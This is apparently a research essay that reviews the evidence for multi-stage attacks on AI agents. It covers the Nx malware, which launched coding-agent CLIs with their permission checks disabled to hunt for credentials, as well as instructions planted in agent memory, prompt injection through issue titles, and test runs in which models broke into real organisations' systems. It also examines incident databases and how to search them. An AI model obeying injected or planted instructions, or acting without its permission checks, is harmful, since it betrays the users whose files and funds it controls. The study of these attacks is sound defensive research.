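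In the Nx compromise, malware already running on the victim's machine tried to start the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q with their permission checks switched off, so that they would help find sensitive files. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority to carry out someone else's instructions.

In the Nx incident, the agents had no implant and the malware instructed them directly, so the first three conditions are not met. It is also hard to tell how much the agents added, because the malware collected credentials itself and published them through the victims' own accounts. The theft would prove the agents' involvement only if investigators could show which files the agents had found. The incident matters more for defence than for the graph, because the malware needed only a clean agent with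 broad access, and checking the model for backdoors would not have helped.

### Looser definitions

Whether anyone has completed an attack "like this" depends on which requirements a reviewer drops.

| Definition | Does any of the five incidents complete it? |
|---|---|
| Matsuoka's full graph | No |
| A planted rule that a model later reads and acts on, causing real damage | No |
| The same, but the rule can be ordinary code in the harness and theft counts as damage | Probably Mini Shai-Hulud |
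| The first and last stages of the promptware chain | Possibly Nx |
| An intrusion in several stages that an agent carries out | Yes, the Hugging Face intrusion and the Anthropic test package |

The answer for Mini Shai-Hulud is only "probably" because Matsuoka's account describes what the worm did in general and doesn't follow one victim from the first infection to a theft caused by the planted settings. The first infection also stole credentials, so it could have caused a victim's loss by itself. Logs from one machine could settle this if they showed the program starting from the agent's settings and then sending out a credential that the first infection had missed.

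Nx is a possible case because a prompt typed directly into an agent counts as initial access in the promptware chain. If at least one agent obeyed and the malware published a file that agent had found, both the first and last stages occurred. That would count as a complete attack under a very loose definition, although the malware had taken over the machine before it prompted the agent.

These answers cover five incidents, using evidence up to 26 August 2026 for the Hugging Face intrusion and 5 August for the others. They do not cover Clinejection, in which the title of a GitHub issue was used to attack an AI agent, or the security company Sysdig's report on JADEPUFFER. Matsuoka's summary of the strongest evidence includes neither. Google and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published reports in September 2026, after his cut-off, and each incident in those reports would need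 its own column.

For Clinejection, the entries for I and D would depend on what happened after the agent read the title. If the agent obeyed at once and stored nothing, the title was a one-off injection. If it left behind an instruction that a later session followed, the case could match the graph more closely than any of the five. Where attackers ran the agent themselves, as in the Taiwan intrusion, the agent was doing what its operators wanted, so the case fails at I however far the intrusion went, unless that agent also planted a rule in somebody else's agent.

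## What can a literature review establish when it finds no complete case?

None of the five incidents in the last section completes Matsuoka's graph, but they were hand-picked. A broader conclusion requires a search for other candidates, and its strength depends on how thorough that search is. Someone who reads the news for an afternoon and a team that spends six months on a planned search can both truthfully report finding no complete case.

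Systematic reviews in medicine, which follow a search plan detailed enough for others to repeat, sometimes find no study that qualifies. In *Empty Reviews*, Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues (2012) counted 376 such reviews in the main database of Cochrane, a network that reviews health research. They made up 8.7 per cent of its active reviews in August 2010. Cochrane then had no specific guidance on reporting an empty result, so Yaffe and colleagues examined what the reviews disclosed, including how many studies the reviewers had excluded or not yet assessed. Readers need those numbers to distinguish a review that rejected 200 near misses from one that had no candidates.

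Reviews also find no qualifying evidence for different reasons. *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* describes two such reviews from 2014. In the first, the only data came from trials whose arms contained completely different groups of patients. In the second, nobody had done a relevant comparison. Matsuoka's result is more like the first, since he found plenty of real incidents but each lacked at least one of his conditions.

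### Running a review that could support a negative finding

The reviewers first define a complete case and publish the definition with a date. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) shows why the definition matters, because it notes that three of the incidents it cites may not count as AI incidents under some definitions.

Next, reviewers list their sources and the languages they will search in. Academic databases are not enough, because victims and security firms mostly publish advisories, incident reports and blog posts, which researchers call grey literature. According to *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (2019), the standard guides to systematic reviews in software engineering did not explicitly discuss grey literature. Garousi and colleagues' *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*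 (2017) addresses that omission and covers the whole process, from choosing sources to assessing their quality and combining the results.

Kumar and colleagues provide a useful model for reviewing agent incidents. They built their registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, threat intelligence, court and regulatory records, and the press. They searched only in English and knew of some events from elsewhere only through English summaries. A review with the same limit should include the words "in English" in its main finding.

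The reviewers also publish their exact search terms, the date of each search and the number of results they read. Choosing terms is difficult because there is no standard vocabulary yet. One report might use the term memory poisoning for a planted note, another promptware, and a third persistent prompt injection. The invented import firm might describe its loss as invoice fraud without mentioning AI, and a search for AI terms would then miss it.

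A search engine may return thousands of results, so reviewers need a rule for when to stop reading. *A global dataset of salmonid biomass in streams* stopped when only four of the last hundred results were relevant. That rule is sensible for a dataset that can do without a few studies, but it is risky for a review concluding that no complete case exists, because one of the unread results could be that case.

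Two people then screen each candidate without seeing each other's verdict. *Optimizing the literature search*, a study of how well medical databases cover the evidence, used only reviews that had done this and had also published a full search strategy and the number of records excluded. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so the second review could catch slips but was not an independent check.

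Merging duplicate reports takes care. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that articles about one incident can appear months or years apart, so an automatic database may split the incident into several entries. Kumar and colleagues looked for shared identifiers, sources and quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles, and their curator checked every proposed match. They merged 115 of 602 candidates, leaving 487 records.

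Mistakes in merging reports can distort the count and also change whether a review finds a complete case. Suppose one report describes a rule planted in the memory of the bookkeeping company's agent in June, and another describes the deletions in September. Neither report describes a complete case on its own, so reviewers who fail to connect them will miss it. Reviewers who wrongly combine reports about two different companies will record a complete case that never happened.

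The reviewers log every exclusion with its reason. The log should separate cases that are missing a step from cases that are only missing evidence of one. Kumar and colleagues kept a separate file of 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a supporting source. With a similar file, readers could see which unresolved cases might be complete.

Finally, the reviewers test the search on cases they already know. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, the team listed 30 articles that a good search should find. They found 25 of them in one database. Their search terms missed two others, and the database did not contain the remaining three. Adding two more sources brought the total to 29.

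That figure overstates how well the search works, because the team had adjusted the terms until they found articles on the list. It is safer to adjust the terms on some known incidents and test them on the rest. The test also needs more than a few incidents. A search that finds 55 per cent of all incidents would find all five from the last section about one time in twenty. With 20 test incidents, a search would have to find 86 per cent of all incidents to have the same chance of a perfect score. Even a larger test can overstate the search's coverage, because known incidents are mostly well-publicised ones, which are the easiest to find.

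Another check is to run extra searches after the review is finished. *Modular literature review* reports 29 such searches, which found four records that the review had probably missed. A screener had wrongly rejected one, and another had relevant results in the full article but not in the abstract. A review could miss an incident report in the same way if the report's summary mentioned stolen files but only an appendix covered the agent's memory.

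### What Matsuoka's finding supports

Matsuoka uses earlier work as the starting point for his model and says that his paper is not an exhaustive survey. Among sources relevant to some part of the attack, he prioritized peer-reviewed papers, reproducible preprints, government evaluations, companies' own advisories and technical investigations. He names no databases, languages or search terms, so nobody can repeat his search.

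A reader can fairly say that a specialist who had defined the attack precisely and read widely about it knew of no complete case by 5 August 2026, but it would be wrong to say that a systematic search of the public record had found none.

Matsuoka's informal search is a smaller weakness for his strict definition than it would be for a looser one, because larger events are harder to miss. If agents had destroyed data across a large fleet and the victims had been unable to recover it, he would probably have heard about it without a formal search. He could much more easily have overlooked a planted note that cost one firm a single payment.

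Relying on published work is a larger weakness for Matsuoka's other negative finding, that nobody has publicly confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model, because a literature review can only find backdoors that someone has looked for. Matsuoka recommends testing a sample of public models directly and reporting the uncertainty. He cites a Microsoft scanner that caught 36 of 41 models deliberately poisoned with one type of backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner therefore has a measured miss rate of about one in eight, at least for backdoors like those in the test, while the literature review has no measured miss rate.

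### What the promptware counts support

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each one covered.

| Stages covered | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks in 2024 | Attacks from 2025 to January 2026 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Four | None | 4 | 9 | 13 |
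| Five | None | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Six or seven | None | None | None | None |
| Any number | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

They call the attacks "prominent" in one place and "popular" in another, but don't explain how they chose them. They also report no search terms, list of exclusions or second coder.

Almost all of the entries are demonstrations, despite the phrase "real-world incidents" in the abstract. Researchers, bloggers and security firms produced 34 of the 36, judging by the references. One of the other two is a newspaper's test of ChatGPT's search tool. A note in the reference list mentions a documented theft of cryptocurrency through hidden text, but the corresponding entry records only manipulated output.

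The remaining entry is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone persuaded it to transfer about $47,000. The money was real, but the press report that Brodt and colleagues cite describes the hacker as winning it on attempt 482, which suggests a contest. If the owner invited people to try, Freysa does not count as an attack in the wild either. In any case, the attack covers only three stages, and all 22 attacks with four or more stages are demonstrations.

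The collection also depends heavily on a few people. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, accounts for 12 of the 36 entries. His blog is also the largest single source in Kumar and colleagues' registry, with 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Ben Nassi, one of the four who wrote the promptware paper, contributed to three of the nine five-stage attacks. This is not improper, since he works on such attacks, but people tend to include the work they know best.

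At least one real theft is missing from the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Brodt and colleagues cite two press reports about AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent that lost about 55 ether in March 2025. One headline says that someone scammed the agent, and the other says that a hacker got into its dashboard. If the hacker used the dashboard as an administrator would, the theft may not have involved prompt injection, which would be a good reason to leave it out. The paper doesn't list the cases it excluded, so readers can't tell whether Brodt and colleagues rejected this one for that reason or didn't consider it.

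If the paper's coding is right, people have demonstrated at least 22 attacks that cover four or more stages, and this holds even if the selection was flawed. None of the 36 attacks covers more than five stages, but that is very weak evidence of how far real attackers have got, because they carried out at most one or two of the 36.

Demonstrations may also stop at five stages because researchers don't need the others. Only one entry includes reconnaissance, only two include command and control, and none includes both, as a seven-stage attack must. Brodt and colleagues note that many attackers plan the later steps in advance for a particular application. A researcher who has already studied the target doesn't need the injected text to explore it, and can demonstrate the attack without keeping remote control of the agent.

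Brodt and colleagues also say that attacks have covered more stages over time. The share covering at least four stages rose from 7 of 12 (58 per cent) in 2024 to 15 of 21 (71 per cent) in the latest period, while the share covering five rose only from 25 to 29 per cent. Nobody outside the group knows how they chose the attacks, so the increase could reflect changes in what researchers published or in what the group noticed.

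### Estimating what a search missed

Reviewers can estimate how many incidents they missed by running two searches and checking how many incidents appear in both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to literature searches.

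Suppose search A finds 60 incidents, search B finds 40, and 20 appear in both, so the reviewers have 80 different incidents. Search A found half of B's incidents. If B's are typical, A found about half of all incidents, and there must be about 120. Chapman's formula, which *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses for disease reports, adjusts this estimate for small numbers:

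$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1 = \frac{61 \times 41}{21}-1 \approx 118$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents each search found, and m is the number both found. The two searches together would have missed about 38 incidents and found 68 per cent of the total. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 90 to 146 for the total, so the estimate is imprecise even if its assumptions hold.

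The most important assumption is that the two searches are independent, meaning that an incident found by A is no more likely than any other to be found by B. For AI incidents this is rarely true. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that the two most prominent databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media. Both are therefore likely to include incidents that made headlines and to miss those that no journalist covered.

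The example below has the same 60, 40 and 20 as before, but the true total is 200.

| Incidents | True number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 40 | 28 (70%) | 24 (60%) | About 17 |
| Barely reported | 160 | 32 (20%) | 16 (10%) | About 3 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The formula still gives 118, because it uses only the bottom row's 60, 40 and 20. The searches have missed 120 incidents, about three times the estimated 38. The reviewers could make a separate estimate for each group, but the estimate for barely reported incidents would depend on only three incidents that both searches found.

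The estimate can also be too high. If A covers English sources and B covers Japanese ones, the overlap may be small even when each search is nearly complete in its own language. Missed duplicates also reduce the overlap. If the reviewers fail to recognise five of the 20 shared incidents, it falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 155.

If neither search finds a complete case, the formula gives an estimate of zero, however bad the searches were. Reviewers therefore have to apply it to a broader class, such as all attacks on agents, and assume that a complete case would be about as easy to find as the others. A dramatic case might be easier to find, but a slow one that the victim never understood would be harder.

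The estimate does not cover incidents that nobody made public. Kumar and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their own duplicates how many events nobody disclosed or found. For example, Matsuoka reports that Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Two of the organisations it contacted had not detected the activity. Before Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July 2026, even a flawless search of public sources would probably have found none of them, and comparing two such searches would not have suggested that they existed.

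### How to word the result

A negative finding should tell readers what the reviewers looked for, where, when and how well. Here is a model for an invented review of attacks like the one on the bookkeeping company:

> We searched 14 named sources in English, Chinese and Japanese for reports published from 1 January 2023 to 30 September 2026. Two reviewers independently screened 640 candidate incidents. We found no incident with public evidence for all five required steps, and in nine incidents at least one required step remains unknown. The search found 17 of the 20 known incidents we had held back to test it. We had no access to private incident records. This finding expires on 31 December 2026.

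Most people will repeat only one sentence of the review, so the reviewers should write that sentence themselves: "A search of 14 sources in three languages found no public report, up to 30 September 2026, of an attack that completed all five steps." An accurate summary of Matsuoka's result would be "Matsuoka found no complete case in the sources he reviewed through 5 August 2026, and did not attempt an exhaustive search."

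Each of the following versions claims more than the invented review found.

| Overstatement | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "There is no complete case on the public record." | The search missed three of the 20 test incidents, and there are sources and languages it did not cover. |
| "No agent has ever been compromised in this way." | Victims may have kept an attack private or failed to recognise it, and any of the nine unresolved incidents may be complete. |
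| "The attack remains theoretical." | The review counted real incidents. It did not test whether the attack works, and a successful demonstration would not have changed its result. |

Readers can also take "no evidence of" to mean that someone examined the relevant evidence and found nothing. In the nine unresolved incidents, the evidence may exist in logs that no outsider has seen. "We found no public report of" is harder to misread.

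### When the finding expires

A review's finding as of a particular date can remain accurate about its sources, but it soon stops describing the present. Brodt and colleagues coded 36 attacks, 21 of which date from the last ten months of their period, after March 2025. Their selection may favour recent attacks, but a year-old finding still leaves out much of what is now public.

Some medical reviewers run "living reviews", which they keep up to date. In the study *LOCATE*, a reviewer recorded the results of update searches every month, and the researchers compared less laborious search methods by the share of relevant studies each one missed. Reviewers of agent attacks could similarly check advisories and incident databases quickly every month and run a full search every three months. The three-month interval is a judgement, but people may cite a review for years if it has no expiry date.

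Some events should prompt an update sooner:

- New evidence appears about an unresolved incident, such as logs in a court case.
- Someone reports an incident that completes more of the required steps than any earlier one.
- A new source opens, for example because a law requires companies to report incidents.
- A widely used product gains a feature that makes the attack easier, such as memory shared between customers.
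- Investigators start using a new name for the attack, which the old search terms would miss.

An update has to cover events from the period already searched, as well as those since. The Hugging Face intrusion took place in July, but OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports on it three weeks after Matsuoka's cut-off. A search limited to events after 5 August would have missed those reports.

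If an update finds a complete case, the reviewers should check when the first public report appeared. If the report appeared after the old cut-off, the earlier finding was correct when they published it. If the report was already in one of their named sources by the cut-off, their search or screening failed, and they should recheck every other negative finding from the same search.

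## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Anyone looking for a complete case of multi-stage compromise would probably start with the public databases of AI incidents. Together they hold thousands of records, but their editors mostly set out to collect harms, so a record may not show the steps that led to the harm. The databases also cover only events that somebody noticed, understood and made public.

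### How an event becomes a record

Someone would have to notice the import firm's loss before it could appear in a database. That would be easy, because the real supplier would soon ask for its money. Data theft is harder to notice because the owner still has the data, and a planted note that nothing has triggered gives no sign at all.

Next, someone has to recognise the AI's part in the event, which the firm could do only by reading its agent's notes. Even published accounts can give little detail about the AI's part. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, the list of attacks in which the attackers used AI, 170 of the 289 entries do not name a model.

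The firm then has to report the incident to someone. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 known incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the AI. The companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7 per cent) in those filings. Companies may leave out of these filings whatever investors would not consider important, so the figure doesn't show how often they disclose incidents elsewhere. It also doesn't show how often they keep quiet about incidents that nobody else knows of, because all 1,901 were already public.

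Researchers who find a weakness before attackers do may have no way to report it to the vendor. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no reporting channel. Among the vendors that did address AI flaws, jailbreaks were one of the most common exclusions.

After disclosure, a source that the database follows has to publish the story. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws only on news outlets. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes public submissions and court rulings as future additions. One false payment by an import firm would probably not make the news. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that reliance on the media makes incident databases miss unreported events and overrepresent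 large English-speaking companies. They present this as a limitation of their data and did not measure the size of the effect.

An editor then has to accept the report. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near misses that implicate an AI system, and its editors do not judge the truth of every factual claim. They decide what to admit using a growing set of rules rather than a fixed definition.

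Finally, someone has to label the record so that others can search for it, and many records are never labeled. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with labels from a detailed harm taxonomy, when the database held more than 750. Labeling takes a lot of work because two annotators classify each incident independently and others then review the result.

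Nearly all of these steps favour sudden, dramatic events at well-known companies. An instruction that stays dormant for seven weeks in the memory of a small firm's agent could be filtered out at any step.

### What one record stands for

| Database | What gets in | What one record covers | Sources | Who labels it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses that implicate AI | An event or a traceable episode, with its reports attached | Public reports | Editors, plus annotators for optional labels | Record numbers up to at least 1646 |
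| OECD monitor | Harms that have happened or plausibly could | A cluster of news articles | News outlets | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent-related disclosures with a retrievable source and a supporting quotation | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 17 kinds of source, searched in English | One curator and one reviewer | 487 in September 2026 |
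| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Published attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected | One attack operation | AI providers, security firms, governments and the press | The site's maintainers | 289 on 17 November 2026 |

MITRE ATLAS is mainly a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, so it does not fit in this table. Kumar and colleagues, who built the Agent Incident Registry, group it with frameworks that organise risks and techniques instead of events. ATLAS also includes step-by-step case studies of attacks, some real and some staged by researchers. These come closer than most incident records to recording the path of an attack, but they don't grade the evidence for each step.

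The sizes in the table cannot be compared directly because the databases count different things. The OECD's monitor has a single entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), for Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that the company had banned for misuse in cyberattacks. For February 2024, *AI Hacking Incidents* has a separate entry for each of five hacking groups that had used ChatGPT. These make up almost a fifth of its 27 entries for that year.

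Grouping many attackers in one record also makes it unclear which attacker did what. According to Anthropic, 54 of the 832 attackers used AI to help move around inside a network they had broken into. A reader of the OECD entry learns that AI helped with this stage and with writing malware, but not whether any one attacker used it for both.

The OECD's total is the largest by far, partly because it includes hazards and partly because software selects and classifies the events. A news service groups articles into events, and a small language model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It then classifies each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using three of the articles. The OECD says it does not independently verify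 the stories. It reports the monitor's output as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.

By comparison, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 records from May to July 2026. The OECD's two figures would give about 900 or 2,800 over the same 92 days. Many of the monitor's entries fail a stricter check. Allmendinger and colleagues took a copy of the monitor's data from early September 2026, removed stories in which AI had caused no harm, and merged duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents from the monitor, about a third of the total it showed two months later.

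*Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) is the monitor's entry for GTG-1002, the spying operation that used Claude. It lists the type of harm as "Economic/Property" and the AI system's task as "Content generation", although the agent was breaking into networks. The entry also includes three articles about how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude. The model that classified the articles marked these three as describing no incident, but they stayed in the cluster. The model's note on another article lists about 30 entities as successfully infiltrated, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

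Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reconstruct an attack. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says that later ones are likely to become a separate event. The public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion came out on four dates in July and August 2026, each more than four days after the last. The software may join some new events to old ones, but it writes an entry's summary and labels when it first adds the entry. The summary would therefore reflect what the press knew in the first few days and miss the best evidence, which came six weeks later.

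### Language models as coders

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label reports from the AI Incident Database by cause and by the severity of ten kinds of harm. Its developers say the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. They had not yet published the supporting study, and they advise users to treat patterns in the data as indicative. People submit reports to the underlying database voluntarily, so better classification cannot make the sample more representative.

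Allmendinger and colleagues also used language models as coders, and published more of their checks. On 100 incidents, their main model's agreement with a human coder gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. But this score covers labels such as the kind of harm and the company responsible. It doesn't test whether a model can judge causation, such as whether a note planted in March caused a payment in May. For most incidents, the reports don't contain the evidence that a human or a model would need to judge that.

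The MIT tracker contains no incidents of its own, so it can't confirm an entry in the AI Incident Database. Other databases overlap less obviously. Kumar and colleagues relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some foreign events, and 31 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* are known only through an incident database. A reviewer who finds the same attack in three databases may still have only one original source.

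### Why 177 entries do not mean that attacks more than doubled

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 attacks in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. At the same rate, 2026 would end with about 201, two and a half times the 2025 total. The maintainers warn that these are counts of published reports, which show "what got noticed and written up".

A rise in reporting alone could produce the same figures. If there were 1,000 such attacks each year, and published accounts covered 8 per cent of them in 2025 and 17.7 per cent in 2026, the list would have 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026. AI companies may have started to report more of the misuse they detect, and security firms may have become better at recognising code written by a model. Editors also find recent reports more easily than old ones.

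The count could also understate the rise in attacks. Once attackers use AI routinely, investigators may stop mentioning it and journalists may lose interest. Some attacks from 2026 will not become public until 2027. So the figures are compatible with a small increase or a very large one.

The mix of entries is somewhat more informative. The maintainers judge that AI carried out attack work itself, beyond assisting a person, in none of the 27 attacks in 2024, 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. That share rose from 16 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2026. It would not have changed if reporting had increased in the same proportion for every kind of attack. But publishers may have favoured attacks that an AI ran by itself, because they make better stories than phishing emails polished by a chatbot.

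Anthropic's data on its banned accounts have the advantage of a known total. The company rated 33 per cent of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months of its study and 56 per cent in the next six. The increase is consistent with the list, though Anthropic did the rating itself and could rate only the accounts it had caught.

Most entries (201) rely on a single publisher, and 57 have two or more. The maintainers grade the use of AI as "confirmed" in 146 entries, "strong" in 110, and "suspected" in 33. None of these grades is evidence for any particular step of an attack.

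The list is also a poor place to look for compromised agents because it covers attackers who use AI. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces. The person who robbed the import firm needed only an email, so that loss might not qualify. The list does include AIXBT, the cryptocurrency agent that lost about 55 ether, in an entry whose name mentions fraudulent prompts. But that entry is labeled "assisted a human", as are the entries for hacking groups that used ChatGPT, so a search by that label would not separate a tricked agent from a chatbot that helped a hacker.

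### A registry built for agents

Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry is the most useful of these databases for the question of full traversal because it records what the agent did, what triggered it and whether anyone suffered real harm.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
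| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Well over half of the registry's records are disclosed vulnerabilities and demonstrations, almost none of which harmed anyone. The share of records with real harm, 38 per cent, therefore depends mainly on how many records of each type the registry contains, and is not an estimate of how risky agents are.

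These labels can greatly shorten a reviewer's search. A complete case needs an attack, an agent based on generative AI that acted on it, and real harm. Kumar and colleagues' breakdown has 47 records that meet all three conditions, 44 of them from attacks in the wild. A reviewer could read the sources for all 47 in only a few days.

A reviewer should also search the failures recorded without an attacker, because some could be compromises that nobody detected. If nobody found the note in the import firm's agent, the payment would look like the agent's own mistake, and a careful coder would record it as one. The same breakdown includes 34 failures without a recorded attacker in which a generative agent acted and someone was harmed. Most probably involved no attacker, but only the agents' logs could rule out a planted instruction.

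Kumar and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the registry. It doesn't count agents or the tasks they perform, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. One record may describe a single victim or a campaign with thousands of victims. They did not code the language or country of each event, so they cannot tell which regions their English-language search missed. They report no measure of agreement between coders because the second review was not independent. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a conflict of interest in deciding what to collect and how to label it.

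The gaps in the data matter most for tracing an attack. The agent's access to tools is listed as "unknown" in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources do not show how security controls performed. The records also contain too little information to analyse the agent's authority or whether the damage could be reversed. Matsuoka's graph needs this information because an attack completes the graph only if the harness allows the action and recovery fails. Coding the records better would not help much, since the original reports mostly omit these details.

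### Why a complete record can still leave the path unknown

If the import firm's loss did reach the registry with every available label filled in correctly, the record would show an office assistant and a memory store as the places attacked, an indirect prompt injection as the way in, an agent that acted, and a real loss. It would also include separate codes for poisoned memory and tool misuse.

All of those labels would fit a different event equally well. An email could have made the agent pay the attacker immediately and also write a false note to its memory that no later session read. The memory would be poisoned and the money gone, but the note would not have caused the loss. Kumar and colleagues assign an average of 2.14 codes from a standard list of agent risks to each record within the list's scope, and 350 records have more than one code. The codes are not ordered in time or linked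 to one another.

General databases record even less of the path. They are modeled on fields such as aviation safety, which aim to prevent the same harm from recurring. *Position* (2024), a proposal for describing AI security incidents, argues that an attack requires different information from other incidents because it involves an attacker. An entry can serve as a warning even if the full cause is unknown, but a claim of full traversal requires evidence of every step.

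To record a path, a database would need some fields for the whole incident and others that editors fill in for each step. The entries below are for the import firm, and the step fields describe the step in March when the agent saved the note.

| Field | Filled in for | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a complete case, with its date | The incident | The required steps, as the reviewers set them before searching |
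| Role of each agent | The incident | Victim |
| Scale and recovery | The incident | One agent; money not recovered |
| Date of the last revision | The incident | The day an editor last checked for new evidence |
| Position and type of step | Each step | Step 2, a write to memory |
| Status | Each step | Observed (the alternatives are "did not happen" and "unknown") |
| Time, and how precise it is | Each step | A morning in March, to the second |
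| Permission used | Each step | The agent's right to edit its own notes |
| Evidence and grade | Each step | An entry in the memory log, with a quotation and its source |
| Link to the previous step | Each step | The account number in the email also appears in the note |
| Outside check | Each step | An investigator has compared the log with the mailbox |

The status field distinguishes steps that did not happen from steps that nobody recorded. Kumar and colleagues already mark missing information for the incident as a whole, and an editor could do the same for each step.

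Editors could fill in very few of these fields from a newspaper article. They would need technical reports, and would have to update the record as new ones appeared. That would be a lot of work for every entry in a database that adds ten a day, but much less for only the few dozen attacks in which an agent acted and someone suffered harm.

### What companies must report, and who can read it

Regulators can demand details that victims would never publish, so their files could eventually hold better evidence than any public database. In December 2026, an attack like the one on the import firm would probably fall outside the AI-specific reporting duties in the EU, California and New York, and outsiders could read very little of what companies do report.

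Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. An agent that reads mail and pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk anyway. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a code of practice sets out the details. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that reports about high-risk systems go to the authorities, not the public.

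California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services since the start of 2026, normally within 15 days. The law covers catastrophic risks, stolen model weights and loss of control over a model, so a poisoned memory at one small firm would not qualify. It exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the office is to publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

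US securities filings are an exception because they are both compulsory and public. But companies only have to disclose incidents that matter to investors, so a large company could lose data through a compromised agent and reasonably decide that the loss was too small to mention.

Companies may report less if they expect rivals or lawyers to read the reports. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU aviation rules, which make reporting compulsory, require identifying details to be removed, and protect people who report from punishment. For AI incidents, they suggest that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to cover many cases. They acknowledge that rare combinations of categories could identify a victim, or disappear when an authority hides small numbers to protect privacy.

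That would be a serious problem in a search for full traversal, because the first complete case would be the rarest combination in the data. An authority could receive a report with evidence for every step and then publish statistics that don't show the case. It could avoid this by applying a public definition to its own files and publishing two counts each year, one of reports that met every condition and one of reports that lacked evidence for some step.

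## How much should the absence of reports lower belief in a threat?

Public records miss many attacks on agents, so a search that finds no complete case cannot rule one out. It can still lower the estimated probability that one has happened, by an amount that depends on the record's sensitivity, which is the probability that a case would appear in the sources searched if it had happened.

The sensitivity of reporting varies with the event. A local newspaper would almost certainly cover a warehouse fire, so if last week's fire isn't in the paper, that is good evidence that it didn't happen. But the paper would be unlikely to report that the warehouse's office agent paid a false invoice, so the lack of a story is no help in determining whether it did.

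### When silence is evidence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors about clinical trials that fail to find a difference between two treatments. In one such trial, researchers concluded that two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins were equally effective. The trial had only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount that mattered to doctors, a trial of this size had only a 5 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Under the usual convention, the chance is also 5 per cent when the treatments do not differ at all. A non-significant result was therefore 95 per cent likely in both cases, so by itself it was no evidence for or against a difference of that size.

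The title is right about that trial, but it is too broad as a general rule. An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains that belief before a search is a weighted average of the belief after finding something and the belief after finding nothing. If finding something would raise the belief, finding nothing must lower it. The size of the drop depends on how likely a real threat would be to leave a trace.

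The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils as the central example in a 2009 paper on this question. Few animals become fossils, so a missing intermediate form counts only a little against two species sharing an ancestor. Similarly, if no one has looked for a planted note, the absence of reports counts only a little against there being one.

### The arithmetic
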